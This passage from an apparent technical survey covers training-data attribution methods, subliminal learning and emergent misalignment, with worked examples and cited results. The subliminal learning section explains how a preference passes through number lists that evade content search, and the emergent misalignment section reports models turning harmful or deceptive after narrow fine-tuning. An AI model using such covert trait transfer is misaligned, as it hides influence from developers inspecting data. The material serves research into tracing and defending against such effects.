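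Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that influence functions do not require a convex loss, and call the belief that they do a common misconception. At a strict local minimum, where the loss rises in every direction, the formula describes how that minimum shifts. The derivation therefore extends to networks with several separate minima, but over-parameterised networks tend to end in flat valleys, where the minimum is not strict.

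To support their view that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than broken, they trained small networks on UCI Concrete, a dataset for predicting the strength of concrete, and predicted the effect of removing individual examples. The predictions barely correlated with the outputs of individual retrained models, but the correlation approached 90% when the researchers averaged outputs over hundreds of seeds. They made the predictions with unrolled differentiation, so this experiment does not show that influence functions would have done as well.

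### Unrolled differentiation for SGD

Unrolled differentiation applies the same idea of slight down-weighting to the updates of a recorded run. Suppose SGD subtracts ηₜ times the sum of the gradients in batch t from the weights θₜ. Down-weighting example k by δ then affects the next weights in two ways. If the batch contains k, the update loses δηₜ∇ℓₖ(θₜ). And if earlier updates have already shifted the weights by δrₜ, the batch gradient changes by δHₜrₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss. Collecting the terms in δ gives

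rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ)rₜ + ηₜ∇ℓₖ(θₜ).

Here I is the identity matrix, and the last term appears only if the batch contains k. The response starts at zero because the starting weights do not depend on the example.

In the previous section, a three-step run from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1 used B once and then A twice. The response to down-weighting B develops as follows:

| Update | Weights afterwards | Response afterwards |
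|---|---|---|
| B | (0, 0.1) | (0, −0.1) |
| A | (0.58, 0.39) | (0.02, −0.09) |
| A | (0.87, 0.535) | (0.03, −0.085) |

Adding the final response to the final weights gives (0.9, 0.45), which is where the run ends without B. The prediction is exact because the model is linear, the loss is squared error and the run uses B only once.

TracIn, a simpler method, leaves out the factors I − ηₜHₜ and adds up ηₜ∇m·∇ℓₖ over saved checkpoints. It would give B zero influence on the prediction for (1, 0), since B's gradient has no component along w₁. The true influence is −0.03 and comes entirely from B's effect on the later updates.

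Software can compute Hₜrₜ without building the Hessian, so this calculation needs little memory for one example. But it requires a separate response vector for each example or group of examples that a developer might remove.

### When do the two methods agree?

In 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function plus a remainder. If SGD converges to local minima, then under certain conditions the response converges, with probability 1, to vectors of the form

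r = H⁺∇ℓₖ(θ*) + r_flat.

The pseudo-inverse H⁺ inverts the curvature in directions where the loss curves and is zero in flat directions, so the first term is the influence function. The remainder, r_flat, lies entirely in flat directions, may never converge, and depends on the history of the training run.

Both terms come from the recursion. The response r settles when the curvature removes as much as example k adds, which happens when Hr = ∇ℓₖ. Flat directions have no curvature to remove the effects of earlier updates, so those effects can remain.

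The theorem has six conditions:

- The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of example k are bounded and do not change abruptly as the weights change.
- The learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, as with a rate of 1/t.
- The weights and the response stay bounded.
- At every local minimum, example k's gradient has no component in the flat directions.
- The non-zero curvatures at the minima all exceed some fixed positive value.
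- Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges fast enough that its distance from its end point, added up over time, stays below a fixed limit.

These conditions are much weaker than the usual requirement of strong convexity, but they still exclude many practical runs. For example, a constant learning rate violates the second condition. If the fourth condition fails, the response grows without limit, because down-weighting the example keeps pushing the weights along the valley. The theorem also excludes runs that converge to a saddle point.

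When a network fits every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero, so the influence function is also zero. Any remaining response lies in the flat directions and depends on the run's history. In linear models such as the two-weight model, this flat component is always zero. After a long run on A and B, unrolled differentiation therefore also gives B a response of zero and, like the influence function, fails to predict the effect of removing B completely.

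To test the theorem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared the two methods on UCI Concrete. The correlation between their predictions rose to about 90% late in training and was higher at lower learning rates. The gradient of the measured output had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so ignoring r_flat made little difference. But the test did not compare either estimate with retrained models, and it used only one small regression task. The paper's training settings for this dataset also include momentum and gradient clipping, which the theorem does not cover.

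On other measures, the history of the run mattered. In tests on UCI Concrete and MNIST, unrolled differentiation was the only method that captured how removing data changed the variance of outputs between runs.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive the influence function without following an optimiser's steps. They treat the final weights as a random draw from a distribution in which weights with a lower loss are exponentially more likely. In the limit where only the lowest-loss weights remain, and under further conditions, shifting each draw by the influence function gives the best approximation to a draw made after some training examples are slightly down-weighted. A version of SGD with added noise produces this distribution, but optimisers such as Adam and Muon are each biased towards particular low-loss solutions.

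### How Adam changes the calculation

Under SGD, removing an example subtracts its gradient from the update and leaves the rest unchanged. Under Adam, the same gradient also enters the running averages m and v, and v divides the update. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derive AdamW-influence, which includes these effects by tracking three responses: r for the weights, p for m and q for v.

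All three are zero until the update from which the method removes example k. If the batch gradient is g and the example's share of it is gₖ, then at that update

p = −(1 − β₁)gₖ

q = −2(1 − β₂)g gₖ,

with the products taken separately for each weight. At later updates, the shifted weights change the batch gradient by Hr, so

p ← β₁p + (1 − β₁)Hr

q ← β₂q + 2(1 − β₂)g(Hr).

After each of these changes, the weights respond by

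r ← (1 − ηλ)r − η[p̂/(√v̂ + ε) − m̂q̂/(2√v̂(√v̂ + ε)²)].

Here λ is the weight decay, and the hats mark Adam's usual correction for starting its averages at zero. The first fraction in the brackets is the effect of the changed numerator in Adam's update, and the second is the effect of the changed denominator.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient for one weight on the first step is 5, including 1 from the example. SGD moves the weight by 0.5 with the example and by 0.4 without it. Adam moves the weight by 0.1 in both cases, because 5 and 4 have the same sign. In the formula, both fractions equal −0.2 and cancel. Adjusting the numerator but keeping the denominator fixed would wrongly give a difference of 0.02. The example still affects later steps, because it has changed m and v.

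These formulas need Adam's running averages from the point when the run used each example, so the final weights are not enough. They also rule out the random projections that many attribution methods use to compress gradients and save memory. A random projection mixes the values for different weights, and *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, points out that Adam's scaling cannot be applied correctly afterwards. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (1, 3) both add up to 4. If Adam divides the first weight's gradient by 10 and the second's by 1, the sums become 1.3 and 3.1, which cannot be worked out from the 4 alone. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random selection of the weights and ignore the rest. Even so, AdamW-influence takes about three times as much working memory and computation as SGD-influence, the corresponding method for SGD.

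### Matching the method to the optimiser

Deng and colleagues trained four kinds of model with AdamW and estimated the influence of individual examples with both methods. They found the correct answers by rerunning training with one example left out of one update. They did this for 200 examples in each MNIST setting and 50 for each language model. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimates and the correct answers:

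| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| | 0.000001 | 0.948 | 0.833 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.027 |
| | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
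| | 0.000001 | 0.767 | 0.523 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence did better in every row. When the researchers trained the MNIST networks with SGD instead, SGD-influence did better at every learning rate. For the convolutional network at a rate of 0.001, it scored 0.808, while AdamW-influence scored 0.036. The gains therefore come from matching the formula to the optimiser.

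The percentage gains can make the method look more accurate than it is. The paper's abstract reports improvements of "10% to over 300%", although its results include a gain of 500%, for the convolutional network at a learning rate of 0.001. That gain raised the correlation from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still close to useless for ranking examples. The fully connected network reached only 0.205 at the same rate, which is the highest used for MNIST in the main results. The fuller results include a rate of 0.01, at which neither network reached 0.05.

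Most of the remaining error comes from treating the run's response to removal as linear. A higher learning rate makes each update larger, which makes the linear estimate less accurate, and later updates carry the errors forward. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling the training data from 512 to 1,024 blocks of 256 tokens lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. At a rate of 0.00001, the same doubling lowered it only from 0.810 to 0.785. Near the end of the MNIST runs, when errors had few updates left in which to grow, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

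Deng and colleagues also derive a way to estimate the error in each example's influence score without retraining. It uses quantities that AdamW-influence already tracks, plus one extra curvature calculation per step. On MNIST, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors, so a developer could use them to set aside the least reliable scores.

The same trade-off appears when a developer uses these scores to choose training data during a run. Looking more training steps ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. For the fully connected network, looking ahead 5 steps worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

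Other work also finds that the optimiser matters. In *OptiSelect* (2026), selecting data with LESS, which accounts for Adam's average of squared gradients, consistently worked better on Adam-trained models than selection that assumed SGD. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) reports a correlation with true contributions above 0.99 for an Adam-based estimator, compared with about 0.11 for SGD-based ones. Shapley values divide credit among examples by their marginal contributions, which is a different target from the effect of leaving an example out of one update. The 0.99 therefore does not contradict the weak correlations that Deng and colleagues found.

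Deng and colleagues estimate only the effect of leaving an example out of a single update. Training GPT-2 took three passes through the data, so an example left out of one update still appeared in others. A high score therefore does not measure what would have happened if the developer had never used the example.

### MAGIC

MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom, calculates the exact derivative of one output with respect to the weight of every training example, over a fixed training run. It starts with the gradient of the output with respect to the model's final weights, then goes through the updates in reverse order. At each update, it loads the model's weights, the optimiser's running averages and the batch. It calculates how much each example in the batch contributed to the output through that update, then carries the gradient back to the previous state. Adding up an example's contributions across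 all updates gives its derivative.

For the run on B, A and A, the gradient of the prediction for (1, 0) starts at (1, 0). It becomes (0.6, −0.2) before the third update and (0.4, −0.3) before the second. Multiplying B's gradient, (0, −1), by the learning rate and by (0.4, −0.3) gives 0.03, which matches the forward calculation. The same backward pass also gives −0.29 for each of A's two uses, so extrapolating from the derivative gives a fall of 0.58 if A is removed. The true fall is 0.87, because the prediction would be 0 without A. The derivative is exact, but the extrapolation underestimates the fall because leaving out A's first use would have made its second update larger.

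Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining with the same seed and data order, and comparing the predicted losses with the real ones. MAGIC's linear datamodelling score was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best existing methods scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, while the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

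Part of this gap arises because TRAK and EK-FAC estimate average effects over many possible runs, but the test scored them on a single run. MAGIC's scores fell when the removals grew to 20% of the data, as the straight-line estimate became less accurate. Random removals are also easier to predict than some removals developers care about. If a developer removes every document about one person at once, the documents' effects can interact strongly, as with the two copies of B.

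The derivative is useful only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight causes a small change in the derivative. Standard training often isn't smooth. Sign descent is an extreme case, because slightly down-weighting an example usually changes no signs, but down-weighting it further can flip one. Ilyas and Engstrom report that developers can often find a smooth variant of a training method, though this may take work.

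A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that sensitivity to small changes fades soon after training begins. But the workaround ignores the effect that examples have during those first steps, and the experiments on the timing of influence suggest that some of the largest effects occur then.

Explaining one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. MAGIC took 15 minutes on one A100 GPU to attribute one CIFAR-10 prediction, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. Those two methods need little extra computation for more outputs, but explaining 1,000 outputs with MAGIC would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

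MAGIC also needs a detailed training log, because the developer must restore the initial state and replay the same batches with the same settings and deterministic arithmetic. Storing every intermediate state would take too much space, so the method keeps a few checkpoints and recomputes the states between them. Their number grows only with log T for a run of T steps. An outsider cannot analyse a published model this way without its optimiser states, batch order and data.

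### TRAK and datamodels

Datamodels estimate influence more directly. The developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear formula that predicts an output from the list of examples in the subset. Each example's coefficient is its average effect on that output, taken over training noise and the other data in the subsets. The developer doesn't have to model the optimiser mathematically, because the retrained models already include its effects.

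Averaging over subsets can reveal effects that leave-one-out influence misses. Suppose the training set for the two-weight model contains A and two copies of B, gradient descent starts from (0, 0), and each random subset includes A and has an even chance of including each copy of B. Adding one copy lowers the prediction for (1, 0) by 0.2 if the other copy is absent and has no effect if the other is present. Each copy therefore has a leave-one-out influence of zero, but a datamodel averages over both cases and gives each copy a coefficient of −0.1. The two coefficients add up to −0.2, the full effect of including B.

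TRAK approximates this kind of prediction with far fewer models. It treats each trained network's output as a linear function of its weights, compresses the gradients with a random projection and applies an influence formula to the resulting small regression problem. It then averages the results over several trained models. The optimiser affects TRAK's scores through the weights of those models, but the formula does not track the updates that produced them. TRAK usually aims to predict the average behaviour of newly trained models, so its scores may be wrong for any particular one.

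### Which question does each method answer?

| Method | Question it answers | How the optimiser enters |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | How would this minimum move if the example counted slightly less? | Only through the choice of minimum |
| SGD-influence and AdamW-influence | How would this run have ended if one update had left out the example? | Through a formula that must match the optimiser |
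| MAGIC | How would this run respond to slightly less weight on the example throughout training? | Through an exact replay of every update |
| TRAK | How would removing the example change newly trained models on average? | Only through the weights of the trained models |
| Datamodels | How does including the example change the output, averaged over seeds and random subsets? | Through retraining |

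Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a perfect method for single runs could also answer questions about averages, by repeating the calculation for many seeds. The reverse isn't possible, because an average doesn't show how any one run differed from it.

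## Can a language model's behaviour be traced to particular training data?

Whether a behaviour can be traced to particular training data depends on the kind of behaviour and on how much data counts as one source. A fact, such as a person's birthplace, usually has documents that state it. A style, such as a preference for short sentences, can come from thousands of documents that cover unrelated subjects and never mention the style. A disposition, or general tendency, such as favouring one animal or giving harmful advice, can come from data with no visible connection to it. The source a developer looks for may be a single document, a group of documents or a whole domain, such as science or fiction.

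### Redundant causes

Suppose 50 documents state the same fact, and a model recalls it whenever its training data include at least five of them. As with the two copies of example B, each document has a leave-one-out influence of zero, although the model knows the fact only because of the group.

Averaging over random subsets of the data revealed the effect of the two copies, but it doesn't help with 50 documents. A random half of the data contains about 25 of them, and the chance that it contains fewer than five is about 1 in 4.5 billion. To see the effect, a developer has to remove at least 46 of the documents together, and so has to know beforehand which documents belong to the group.

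A document that states a fact may also have little influence on the model's answer. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* cites a 2025 finding by Chang and colleagues that highly influential examples do not always state the fact in question, although this mismatch is smaller in larger models.

### Tests with planted facts

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a model on invented facts, because they then know which documents taught it each fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on documents about fictitious functions that each return a constant value. They then asked the model about each function in a format the documents had not used. They scored attribution methods by recall. If N documents taught a fact,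 recall was the share of those documents that the method ranked in its top N. They averaged results over three seeds.

As N rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the questions' format reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. In a second task, with invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32.

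Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to tokens that the model already predicts well. Language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The gradient of this loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is therefore only 1% as large as the log-odds gradient. If the model has thoroughly learned the token that states a fact, that token adds almost nothing to the document's score. The influence function similarly misses the effect of perfectly fitted examples.

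In one test with 50 facts, 50 documents per fact and an equal number of distracting documents, a simple comparison of gradients had a recall of 0.01, no better than choosing at random from the 5,000 documents. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall to 0.30, and using log-odds gradients instead raised it to 0.35. Doing both raised it to 1.00.

This is a large improvement, but recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, not whether it predicts the effect of removing them. On a separate benchmark that does use retraining, log-odds gradients improved the results of three methods by up to 4.9 times.

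BM25, a search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well in both tasks because the functions and rules had distinctive names. In *DATE-LM* (2025), attribution methods instead outperformed BM25 on a test that systematically altered the facts so that shared words no longer identified the source. Retraining confirmed that these methods had found influential examples. Word search therefore works well only when the question and its source share rare words. *DataDignity* (2026) describes a harder test, which adds 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles to a model's training data, along with misleading documents on the same topics, and rewords the questions so that they share fewer words with the articles.

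### Tests by removal and retraining

Retraining a model without some of its data directly tests whether that data caused a behaviour, as in the experiments with MAGIC. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applies a similar check to small models as they learn mathematics. For each of four stretches of training in a model with 152 million weights, the researchers retrained without each of 48 different sets of data blocks and compared the change in loss on eight queries with the sum of the removed blocks' attribution scores. The median correlation was 0.99 in three of the stretches but 0.86 in the one where the model first began to answer correctly, which is where a developer might most want to know what taught the model the skill.

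The standard deviation of the loss changes was also 44 times smaller in the last stretch of training than in the first, so a high correlation late in training can reflect the ranking of very small effects.

Finding the documents that most influenced one particular output is a different task from predicting the effect of removing random documents. To test how well a method finds influential documents, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrains a model from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 documents that the method ranks highest, which make up at most 0.6% of the training set. Removing the documents selected by the paper's own method, DABGO, raised the loss on the target text more than removing those selected by BM25 or two other attribution methods. The retraining test covered only four texts, so it gives little idea of how often DABGO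 would succeed.

### Which domains matter during pretraining?

To study whole domains without retraining, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* uses saved checkpoints. It defines the contribution of an update as the reduction in squared distance to the run's final weights θ*:

‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²

In the two-weight model, gradient descent on A moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.3) in its first step and eventually to (1.2, 0.6). The first step reduces the squared distance to the final weights from 1.8 to 0.45, so it contributes 1.35. The second step contributes about 0.34. An update that moves the weights away from their final values contributes a negative amount.

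The researchers divided each update's contribution among its examples as if the optimiser were SGD, although the models were trained with an adaptive optimiser. They also used the nearest earlier checkpoint in place of the exact weights at each step. To check this second approximation, they replayed parts of the training run of a model with 70 million weights. The rank correlation between the approximate values and those computed from the exact weights, both assuming SGD, was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late.

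The analysis covered 18 training runs from two public collections. Six were Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, and twelve were PolyPythias runs with 160 million or 410 million weights and different seeds. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, science and computing texts were common among the texts that contributed least in the first half of training. Later, they made up a smaller share of this group, and literature became more common. Difficult texts contributed most in the middle of training.

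Models of the same size trained with different seeds mostly followed the same pattern, but the pattern depended on size. In the models with 70 million and 160 million weights, science and computing texts became more common among the lowest contributors towards the end of training, the reverse of what happened in larger models. The researchers suggest that small models go through the same phases more slowly. No trend in the highest contributors held for all six sizes.

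In every 410-million-weight run except the failed one with seed 3, science and computing texts were prominent among the lowest contributors early on and became less so later.

They also compared runs that supposedly differed only in their starting weights and found almost identical patterns, while changing the data order caused slightly more variation. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that the PolyPythias models released for this comparison did not have different initialisation seeds. If so, the similarity between those runs is not evidence that initialisation matters little. The runs that changed the whole seed are still informative, although they do not separate the effects of initialisation and data order.

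The measure also depends on which checkpoint is treated as the end of the run. Using step 140,000 instead of the final step, 143,000, barely changed the ranking of examples, but using step 30,000 produced a ranking that had a correlation of −0.55 with the original. Distance between weights is also a poor guide to differences in behaviour, so a high contribution does not show that a domain taught the model any particular skill. When the researchers scored examples by their effect on the loss in one domain, they did not consistently find the shift from literature to science.

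### Subliminal learning

Content may be no guide at all to what data teach. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through data that never mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A developer instructs a model, the teacher, to love cats.
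2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the developer discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The developer fine-tunes a second copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. The developer asks the student for its favourite animal, and it now answers "cat" more often than before.

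Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the teacher and student start from the same weights and have extra outputs that play no part in classifying digits. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits without any training on the extra outputs. The student then learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it becomes better at classifying digits.

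### The gradient argument for shared starting weights

Training the teacher changes weights that also affect its unrelated outputs, so a student that starts from the same weights can copy those outputs by making part of the same change to its own weights.

Let both models start at θ₀, and let training move the teacher by Δ. If J is the matrix of slopes of the unrelated outputs with respect to the weights, those outputs change by roughly JΔ. A student at θ₀ that takes one gradient descent step to match them, with a squared loss and learning rate η, moves by

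ηJᵀJΔ.

The dot product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's movement left the outputs unchanged. If the teacher took a small gradient descent step on some task, Δ points opposite the gradient of that task's loss, so the student's step also lowers that loss.

In the two-weight model, suppose the teacher trains on A from (0, 0) and reaches (1.2, 0.6). The student trains only on the teacher's output for the input (1, −1), which is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. The results for two students that both initially predict 0 for A are:

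| Student's starting weights | Weights after copying the teacher | Prediction for A before | Prediction for A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the same as the teacher | (0.3, −0.3) | 0 | 0.3 |
| (1, −2) | (−0.2, −0.8) | 0 | −1.2 |

Both students copy the teacher's output perfectly. The first moves towards A's target of 3 without seeing A, while the second moves away from it. The same training example has opposite effects on their predictions because they started from different weights. If the input were (1, −2) instead, the teacher's output would be 0, as it was before training, and the first student would learn nothing.

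The theorem covers only a small step near the shared starting weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that over many steps a student can fit the teacher's outputs while moving in directions unrelated to the hidden trait. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that, in the digit experiment, the gradient for copying the extra outputs stayed weakly but consistently aligned with the gradient for classifying digits throughout training, and that this alignment helped cause the effect. A proposed defence weakened the alignment but didn't stop the student from acquiring the trait.

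In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing a teacher language model to love cats acts much like adding a fixed vector to its activations, and that fine-tuning a student model on numbers the teacher generates gives the student a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why the effect is weak between them.

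### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between independently initialised models, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared initialisation is required. Tang and colleagues tested this by varying one property at a time. They used Pythia models with 160 million weights and OLMo models with 1 billion, and retrained two Pythia models to get starting weights that really differed. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did:

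| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialisation, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
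| OLMo, different initialisation, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer exceeds chance in every row, so it does not strictly require shared initialisation. The count tests whether transfer exists, and differences between rows indicate its strength only roughly. Even so, the effect was much larger when teacher and student were the same model. This fits the gradient argument, which concerns the student's weights at the start of fine-tuning. Two models with the same random initialisation have different weights at that point if they were pretrained on different data.

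The researchers also tried a method in which the student writes text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and pairs in which teacher and student were the same model had no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, excluding animal names removed almost all transfer from the 160-million-weight Pythia model to the 410-million-weight one, while some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore have come through the probabilities for animal names.

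Whether a preference transfers also depends on the student's stage of pretraining. With this second method, teachers made from a checkpoint at step 2,000 could pass a preference to students from later checkpoints. Teachers made from later checkpoints had a stronger preference but passed almost none of it to a student from step 2,000.

### Fine-tuning settings and optimisers

Subliminal learning depends heavily on how the student is fine-tuned. Most experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction for each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits how many separate directions it can change. Nief and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that answered "cat" 9.5% of the time before training. The rate rose to 39.0% after training at rank 8, but only to 10.7% at rank 2, and it fell to 1.2% at rank 256. Training all the weights removed the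 effect. The effect also disappeared without the system prompt used in training, when the rank-8 student answered "cat" only 2.6% of the time.

Some of these limits may not be general, because Tang and colleagues found transfer in the small Pythia model when they trained all its weights. Results on optimisers also conflict. Nief and colleagues found similar transfer with AdamW, Muon and SGD, but Blank and colleagues found none when they trained the same Qwen model with plain SGD, even when it reached a similarly low training loss. They attribute this to a few weights with very large gradients, which dominate SGD's updates but which Adam scales down. Tang and colleagues got SGD to work in Pythia with a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. An adaptive optimiser is therefore probably not essential, but it makes the effect easier to produce.

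Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation in the effect came from the seed used to generate the teacher's numbers, not the one used to train the student. Two students trained on different random samples from the same teacher can therefore differ more than two students trained on the same sample with different seeds.

### Searching training data by content

A developer would find no reference to cats in the number lists, whether by searching for "cat" or by reading every list. More careful searches also find little. In the experiments where students wrote their own training text, Tang and colleagues removed every text that named an animal or used a related word. They then asked a much larger language model to look for any reference, however subtle, to the teacher's favourite animal. It flagged 0.29% of the remaining texts, compared with 0.09% for control students whose teachers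 had no such preference.

In some cases the signal is a property of the whole dataset. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the teacher's lists with random ones, drawn from the distribution of the lists' first numbers. In three Pythia models, the new lists kept 40–92% of the transfer, even though their order was random. In OLMo they kept only 5–36%, and in earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Where frequencies carry the signal, no single list is responsible, so attribution has to consider the lists as a group.

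The developer may also be looking for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models often gained related preferences as well, and that a competing preference often grew more than the teacher's preference did.

Content search remains useful for tracing facts, because the source usually contains the relevant words. To trace a disposition, a developer also needs to know which model generated the data and which weights the student started from. Data that look harmless, and are harmless to one model, can change the behaviour of another. Gradient-based attribution takes the student's weights into account, so it could in principle detect such data. Blank and colleagues found that the average gradient on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats pointed slightly towards the cat vector. But they averaged over 1,024 prompts, and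 the signal in a single list of numbers is probably too weak to identify that list.

### Emergent misalignment across seeds and datasets

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In this effect, called emergent misalignment, the connection between data and behaviour is relatively easy to see but still surprising.

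Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with several seeds. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion weights, only two showed it consistently across seeds. Larger models were more susceptible. Stopping training earlier often avoided the problem, including in 67% of cases where medical fine-tuning would otherwise have made a model untruthful on other subjects. Whether the same narrow data produces broad misalignment can therefore depend on the model, the seed and the length of training.

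Other changes to training made less difference. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule on one narrow dataset to look for solutions that fitted the data equally well without the broad misalignment, but found no strong examples. They could also predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores on different questions from its internal responses to those questions before fine-tuning, so much of the outcome may depend on the starting model. These results are consistent with the benefit of early stopping, because a run that stops early usually fits the narrow data less closely.

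*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. At first, a few well-behaved examples appeared to reverse it almost immediately. When the researchers removed a superficial difference between the datasets but kept their meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A developer may therefore attribute the behaviour to the meaning of the examples when it came from how they were written.

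Different data can also produce similar rates of misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data. On questions outside those subjects, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. A developer could not identify the responsible dataset from the misalignment rate alone.

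Describing the behaviour in more detail might narrow the search for the training data behind it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open models across 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different rates of each kind. They also warn that overall rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, so two studies can disagree about whether the same data caused misalignment even if the models behave alike.

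## When has a model unlearned its data?

The forget set is the training data that a developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest. Retraining from scratch on the retain set removes the forget set's influence, but for a large model it takes about as much compute as the original training. Unlearning methods therefore modify the existing model to try to get the model that retraining would have produced. This assumes that retraining would produce one particular model.

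In the two-weight model, all three procedures end at (1, 1) when trained on A and B, but if B is the forget set, each has a different target:

| Retraining procedure | Weights without B | Distance from (1, 1) | Average squared difference in predictions for (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1.2, 0.6) | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
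| Gradient descent from (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 2.24 | 2.5 | 2 |

A developer who has only the final weights and the data can't tell whether unlearning B requires a small change, a large one or none.

### Weights, predictions and distributions

One definition of unlearning requires weights close to those of a retrained model, so it can reject a model that behaves correctly. For example, the two networks that compute |x|, with input weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), have identical outputs but weights about 2.8 apart.

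Retrain equivalence compares predictions instead. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, average the squared difference between the two models' predictions over a test set and require the average to be at most a tolerance ε. With a tolerance of 0.2 on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the unchanged model at (1, 1) passes if the procedure is gradient descent from (0, 0) but fails if it starts from (0, 3). The result also depends on the test inputs. Every model in the table predicts 3 for A's input, so the difference on that input is zero.

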